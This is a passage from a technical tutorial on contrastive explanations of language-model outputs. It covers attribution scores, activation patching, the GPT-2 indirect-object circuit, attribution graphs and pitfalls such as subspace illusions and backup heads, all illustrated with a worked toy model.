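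The theorem doesn't cover Yin and Neubig's three methods, because their scores aren't complete. In the earlier example where "dog" and "stop" help only together, the erasure scores summed to 8, although the two words together added only 4. ALTI-Logit and AttnLRP aren't exactly complete either. But being outside the theorem doesn't make any of these methods reliable. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient correctly detects whether a model is sensitive to a sufficiently small change, but it can be wrong about larger changes, and replacing a word is usually a large one.

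The theorem also doesn't cover features that only mark a word as present or absent, although Bilodeau and colleagues say it extends to features with more than a few distinct values. And it doesn't apply to a model as simple as the toy, whose scores do show each word's effect on the logit difference.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and training might tend to produce models for which the scores work better. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested networks, none of them language models, trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They used the scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Gradients and two related methods sometimes did much better than guessing on the tabular data, but no method did on the images.

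They recommend stating exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on changed inputs. For example, suppose we want to know whether changing ten pixels by up to 5 per cent can change the output by more than 1 per cent. If the output can't change too steeply, about 20,000 runs will detect this with a probability of over 90 per cent and never raise a false alarm. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. (*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) claims a separate limit, which is that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete.)

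### Which senses a score supports

A contrastive erasure score comes closest to Pruss's sense 5, in which r would not have explained the foil as well as it explains the fact. If explaining an output means raising its logit, a positive score shows that the word contributed more to the fact's logit than to the foil's. But we also need the word's score for the fact alone, because every sense requires r to explain the fact. If "quietly" lowered the logit of "barking" by 1 and that of "walking" by 3, its contrastive score would be 2, even though it does not explain "barking".

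Reporting the scores for fact and foil separately also helps us check sense 4, in which r would not have explained the foil. "Dog" fails because its score for the foil, "walking", is 2, while "stop" passes with a score of −1. Their contrastive scores, 1 and 2, are both positive, so they don't show this difference. The separate scores are enough for a sampled output, but under greedy decoding we should recalculate them on the nearest input that gives the foil.

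The other senses need different checks. The table applies them to "dog" as an explanation of why the toy model produced "barking" rather than "walking". As before, a word counts as explaining an output if it raises the output's logit.

| Sense | What to check | Result for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the word's score for the fact | met, with a score of 3 |
| 5, and normally 7 | whether its score for the fact is higher than for the foil | met, 3 against 2 |
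| 4 | its score for the foil | not met, with a score of 2 |
| 3 and 6 | the same, since neither can hold if 4 fails | not met |
| 2 | the probabilities of fact and foil over a stated range of inputs that contain the word | met if more than about 29% of them also contain "stop" |
| 8 | the logit difference on this input | met, with a difference of 1.5 |
| 9, 10 and 11 | a proof that no input in a stated range is an exception | not met, since "walking" wins without "stop" |

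For Lipton's and Miller's causal accounts, we also need to see what the model produces when the word changes. Erasure already includes such a run, so we only have to look at the output as well as the logits. Gradient scores, ALTI-Logit and relevance propagation don't involve a run on a changed input, so we still have to change the word and run the model. They can suggest which word to change first, which is useful in a prompt of 12,000 tokens.

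## Exchanging internal states between paired inputs

Erasing a word from a prompt shows whether the model's choice depends on that word, but not which parts of the model carry the word's effect. *Activation patching* tests those parts directly by copying an internal state from a run on one input into a run on another and measuring how the output changes.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To find the states responsible for "Rome" rather than "Paris", we can take these steps:

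1. Choose a second prompt that differs in one respect, such as "The Louvre is in".
2. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt and save its internal states.
3. Run the model on the Louvre prompt, but overwrite one state with the saved one and let the model recalculate everything that depends on it.
4. Compare the logit difference between "Rome" and "Paris" with its value in an ordinary run on the Louvre prompt.
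5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every other state of interest.

A state can range from everything a layer passes on at one position to the output of one neuron. Many studies exchange the outputs of *attention heads*, the separate units that make up the attention part of each layer.

### What the second prompt holds fixed

The Louvre prompt plays the same role as Jones in Lipton's question about paresis. Lipton's difference condition requires a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the other case. Both prompts are English sentences about where a landmark is, so a state that carries only this information is the same in both runs, and exchanging it changes nothing. Setting a state to zero does not control for this shared information, because it can affect the output by removing anything the state carries.

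The second prompt therefore determines which causes the experiment can find, much as the choice of comparison determined whether drought or a lack of reserves explained India's famine. If we pair the Colosseum prompt with the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro", we trace where the model represents the language. If we pair "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of", we trace what determines which fact the model recalls about the Colosseum.

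The next table adapts Heimersheim and Nanda's examples for the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", which the model should complete with "Mary".

| Names in the altered prompt | What the exchange can trace |
|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | which name is the answer, and its position |
| Mary and John … Mary | which name is the answer, but not its position, since it is still the second name |
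| John and Mary … Alice | whether a name occurs twice |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | all of these together |

### A worked example

Suppose the toy model first copies d, the input for "dog", into two internal states, a and b, and then calculates its logits from them:

- barking = 2.5a + 0.5b + s + 2f
- crying = 1 + s + 2f
- walking = 1.5 + 2a − s + 2f

These are the same logits as before on every input. Let the original prompt be the full input and the altered prompt be the one without "dog". The logit difference between "barking" and "crying" is 2 on the original and −1 on the altered prompt. The usual score for an exchange is:

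(patched difference − altered difference) / (original difference − altered difference)

A score of 1 means that the exchange restored the whole difference, and 0 means that it had no effect. Copying a from the original run into the altered run raises the difference from −1 to 1.5, for a score of 2.5/3, or 0.83. Copying b raises it only to −0.5, for a score of 0.17. With greedy decoding, copying a changes the output from "crying" to "barking", while copying b leaves it unchanged. Both prompts contain "Stop" and "from", so exchanging states that carry only those words scores 0.

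### Restoring the fact or breaking it

We can also copy states in the other direction, from the altered run into the original one. Researchers call the original prompt *clean* and the altered one *corrupted*. *Denoising* copies a clean state into the corrupted run to see whether the model recalls the fact again, while *noising* copies a corrupted state into the clean run to see whether the model stops recalling it. Heimersheim and Nanda associate denoising with sufficiency and noising with necessity.

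In the example above, the two agree because the effects of a and b add, but they can disagree completely when states interact. The table shows the effect of exchanging a alone for three ways of calculating the lead of "barking" over "crying".

| Lead of "barking" | Share of the difference restored by denoising a | Share removed by noising a |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5a + 0.5b − 1 | 83% | 83% |
| 4ab − 1 (both states needed) | 0% | 100% |
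| 4(a + b − ab) − 1 (either state enough) | 100% | 0% |

In the last two rows, exchanging b gives the same results as exchanging a. So someone who tried only denoising would miss both states in the second row, and someone who tried only noising would miss both in the third.

"Sufficient" here means sufficient given everything else in the altered run. A late state can easily meet this standard because it already reflects the earlier ones. For example, copying the last state before the logits always restores the whole difference. That is close to using the output to explain itself, which Pruss's rule about explanantia excludes.

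*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that an average effect over many prompts shows only that a state is one way of controlling the output. The state is necessary for a specific input if the output would have been different without it, which depends on what we hold fixed. We can compute this by noising a single run, but we have to report which replacement we used and which later states we allowed to change.

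### The indirect-object study

The example with John and Mary comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The paper studies how GPT-2 small predicts the indirect object ("Mary") rather than the subject ("John"). Across 100,000 sentences generated from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, the logit of the indirect object was on average 3.56 higher than that of the subject, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. It was higher in 99.3 per cent of sentences.

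That figure depends on the foil. The average probability of the right name was only 49 per cent, because other words could also come next. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small got 79.7 per cent of prompts right when the expected next token was the indirect object. The two sets of prompts differed, but part of the gap may come from tokens other than the subject's name.

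Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits using *path patching*. This exchanges a head's output only along its direct route to a chosen later part of the model, without recalculating the other heads in between. For the altered prompts, they used three unrelated names. They found a *circuit*, a part of the model responsible for a particular behaviour, made up of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Its main steps are:

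- *Duplicate token heads* mark that "John" has occurred before.
- *S-inhibition heads* use this to turn later attention away from "John".
- *Name mover heads* copy the name they attend to, which is now "Mary", to the output.

Two other heads, the *negative name movers*, lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues suspect that these heads keep the model from being too confident.

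They tested the circuit in three ways. They removed a head by replacing its output with its average output over prompts that had three unrelated names.

- *Faithfulness* means that the circuit alone performs like the whole model. It kept 87 per cent of the logit difference.
- *Completeness* means that removing the same heads from the circuit and from the model leaves them performing alike. This held for randomly chosen heads and for whole classes of heads, but a search for the worst case found a gap of 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference.
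- *Minimality* means that every head matters, at least once some others are gone. Each head changed the logit difference by at least 1 per cent of its original value.

They also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model relies on repetition to rule out "John", repeating "Mary" should cause errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the subject's name had the higher logit on 23.4 per cent of prompts, up from 0.7 per cent. Adding a sentence about John instead lowered the share to 0.4 per cent. This is good evidence that repetition matters, though Wang and colleagues admit that people could have found such prompts without the circuit.

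### How the choice of metric and altered prompt changes the result

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared two ways of altering a prompt: replacing a key word with a similar one, such as "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum", and adding random noise to the numbers that represent the word. In tests of factual recall on GPT-2 XL, the peak effect of the middle layers was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement.

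Zhang and Nanda found signs that noise disrupts the model's normal calculation. On ordinary indirect-object prompts, the name movers give 0.58 of their attention to the right name. When the names are swapped, they behave the same way with the roles reversed, but when noise is added, they divide their attention almost equally between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the S-inhibition heads' states recovered the whole logit difference after replacement but only about half of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend replacing words where possible.

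The choice of which words to alter also matters. When they altered the second mention of the subject, their exchanges found at most one of the three name movers. When they altered the first mention and the indirect object instead, nearly every method found all three.

They also advise against measuring the effect by the fact's probability. After the names are swapped, the right name's probability averages only 0.03, so no exchange can lower that average by more than 0.03. As a result, one of the negative name movers was missed using probability but found using the logit difference. The logit difference is also unaffected by a head that raises the logits of all names equally, just as it is unaffected by "from" in the toy model.

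Later work confirms that these choices matter. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of a group of neurons in several language models. Setting neurons to zero and replacing their states with states from other inputs gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons.

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits to test whether the more faithful one also did better on new prompts. For one discovery method, ranking by faithfulness was wrong for 24.4 per cent of pairs when the replacement states came from other prompts, and for 46.2 per cent, close to chance, when they were averages.

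### Attribution graphs

Exchanging states requires a suitable second prompt, which is often hard to construct for a real failure, as *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* notes. An *attribution graph* uses a single prompt. It shows how the prompt's words contribute to intermediate states and how those states contribute to the output.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) replaces a model's *MLPs*, the parts of each layer that process every position separately, with a substitute that is easier to interpret. The substitute has millions of *features*, but only about a hundred are active at each position. People can label many of them, for example as responding to the word "digital". With the best substitute, an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original about half the time.

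For each prompt, a correction is added for the remaining error, and attention is fixed at its values in the original model. The outputs then match the original model's exactly, and the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, words and corrections. Each contribution is an edge in the graph.

These graphs end at the logits of single tokens, but the last steps are linear, so we can get the contributions to a logit difference by subtracting the foil's edges from the fact's. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source program on PyPI for making attribution graphs, calculates the direct effect of each feature on each output logit, which we need for this subtraction. Ameisen and colleagues rank features by their total influence and remove the weakest from the graph. That ranking ignores whether effects are positive or negative, so we should recalculate it for the logit difference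 instead of subtracting one token's ranking from the other's.

For example, their 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". One path in the graph starts at "plays" and "sport" and raises the logits of "basketball", "football" and other sports. Another starts at "Michael Jordan", raises the logit of "basketball" and lowers that of "football". If the foil is "football", the second path explains the contrast, and the first matters only if it raises one sport more than the other. If the foil is "the", the first path may matter a lot.

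To check a graph, Ameisen and colleagues change features in the original model and see whether the effects match the graph's predictions. In Claude 3.5 Haiku's calculation of 36 + 59, they suppressed the features for the final digit 6, and the answer changed from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9. Suppressing the features for the final digit 9 gave 91, not the 92 that would fit adding 6 to 6. Across 20 prompts, the graphs' estimates of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects.

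Some of these checks are uninformative. Ameisen and colleagues point out that when attention is held fixed, an experiment is almost certain to confirm the direct effect of one feature on the next. Only effects further downstream test the graph, and the substitute model predicts those less accurately the more layers they pass through.

Fixing the attention also leaves unexplained why the model attended where it did. When Haiku answers a multiple-choice question with "B", the graph traces this to the "B" in the prompt but doesn't show how the model identified option B as correct. The indirect-object task would pose the same problem, since the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend.

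Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues have since reported replications and extensions of attribution graphs by researchers at several organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI.

### States that no prompt produces

In the worked example, a and b are both copies of d, so a prompt can give a the value 1 or b the value 0, but never both. Copying only a into the altered run produces that combination.

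*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found unnatural states in many kinds of experiments. These states may be harmless, but they can activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. The output may then change as the researcher expected, but for the wrong reason.

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' responses, includes a check for this. It measures how far a patched state lies from the states seen in ordinary runs, allowing for their usual spread, and flags distances above 2. If a flagged exchange also has an effect of at least 10 per cent of the original difference, the library labels it as probably spurious. The threshold needs adjusting for larger states, because an ordinary state of 100 numbers typically has a distance of about 10 by this formula. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*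 (2026) provides cases for testing such detectors, in which researchers know whether an exchange is misleading.

### The subspace illusion

Researchers sometimes exchange only one aspect of a state, such as a weighted sum of some of its numbers. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such an exchange can produce the intended change in output by activating an otherwise dormant pathway.

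Suppose the toy model has three internal numbers, x, y and z, where x and y both equal d and z is 0 on every input. The lead of "barking" over "crying" is 3x + 6z − 1, so y has no effect on it. We exchange only the sum y + z, dividing any change equally between the two. The sum is 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the one without "dog". Copying the original sum into the run without "dog" sets y and z to 0.5 each and leaves x at 0. The lead becomes 3 × 0 + 6 × 0.5 − 1 = 2, the same as on the original prompt.

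The exchange gets a perfect score, although x carries the effect of "dog" on every real prompt. Noising doesn't reveal the mistake, because copying the sum from the altered run into the original one lowers the lead from 2 to −1. But exchanging y and z in full doesn't change the lead, since z is 0 in both runs.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues object that this definition of an illusion also covers explanations that seem intuitive and desirable. They attribute the illusions that Makelov and colleagues observed in practice to how those researchers trained and evaluated their method. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* describes the dispute as being about how common the problem is. Makelov and colleagues don't reject all such exchanges, but they ask for further evidence that the model normally uses the exchanged part.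 That seems reasonable, since the example above shows that a perfect score alone can't establish this.

### Backup heads

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers from GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads, which they call *backup name movers*, had taken over. Someone who tested the name movers only by removing them might conclude that they hardly matter.

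Path patching avoids this mistake by holding the other heads fixed instead of recalculating them, so the backups can't respond. Halpern's definition handles Billy's stone in much the same way.

Heimersheim and Nanda add that backups usually compensate only in part. In one study they made up for about 70 per cent of the lost effect, leaving about 30 per cent visible. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews evidence of similar redundancy in a much larger model, Llama-2 7B, where several pathways write the same answer at once.

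### Several circuits that pass the same tests

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on simple logical tasks, keeping them small enough that every candidate explanation could be listed. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, a single circuit could have several interpretations, and the same network could match more than one algorithm.

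*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. Two internal states copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit that keeps only the first state reproduces every output, and so does one that keeps only the second. The circuits are the same size, so a preference for smaller circuits can't decide between them. Setting one state to 0 in the full model leaves the output unchanged, but doing the same in the circuit that keeps only that state makes it fail. Testing single states therefore shows that the full model contains both pathways.

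Larger models can have the same problem. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses the term "strong non-uniqueness" for cases where two circuits perform almost as well as the full model but share few connections. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested whether circuits obtained through different but defensible choices of method describe the same mechanism, and found that they were not functionally interchangeable.

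Proofs can remove some of the uncertainty. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) finds circuits with guarantees over a whole range of inputs, but its example shows how hard it is to ensure the circuits are minimal. A small network calculates v₁ − v₂ + v₃, where all three states equal the input x, which ranges from 0 to 1. Setting only v₁ or only v₂ to zero changes the output, but setting both to zero doesn't. A search that removes one state at a time would therefore keep both.

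If copying one state changes "Mary" to "John", that result holds however many circuits pass the other tests. But if more than one circuit passes, that undermines the claim that any particular one is *the* reason the model produced "Mary".

### Which senses a successful exchange supports

Suppose we explain why the toy model produced "barking" rather than "crying" by saying that state a had the value 1. In the worked example, copying a from the altered run into the original run changes the output to "crying". So a was a cause of the fact, and its value was different in the comparison case, as Lipton's condition requires. The exchange also produced the foil rather than a third output, which supports the claim that a is a contrastive cause in Miller's sense.

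For Pruss's senses 4 and 5, we need to know how the exchange affects each logit. Copying a into the altered run raises the logit for "barking" by 2.5 and leaves the logit for "crying" unchanged. If explaining an output means raising its logit, a meets both conditions. As with attribution scores, the change in the logit difference alone would not show this.

An exchange gives little support to the senses based on probability (2 and 8) or entailment (9 to 11). These senses need the same further checks as they do with attribution scores.

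One exchange gives a result for one pair of prompts. Averaging over many pairs estimates the effect for prompts of the same kind, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn against applying that estimate to other kinds. In the indirect-object study, for example, when a prompt mentions "Mary" again, the S-inhibition heads also attend to the second "Mary", a behavior the original analysis doesn't cover. And in GPT-2 medium, the next larger model, some of the heads that directly affect the logits don't attend to either name.
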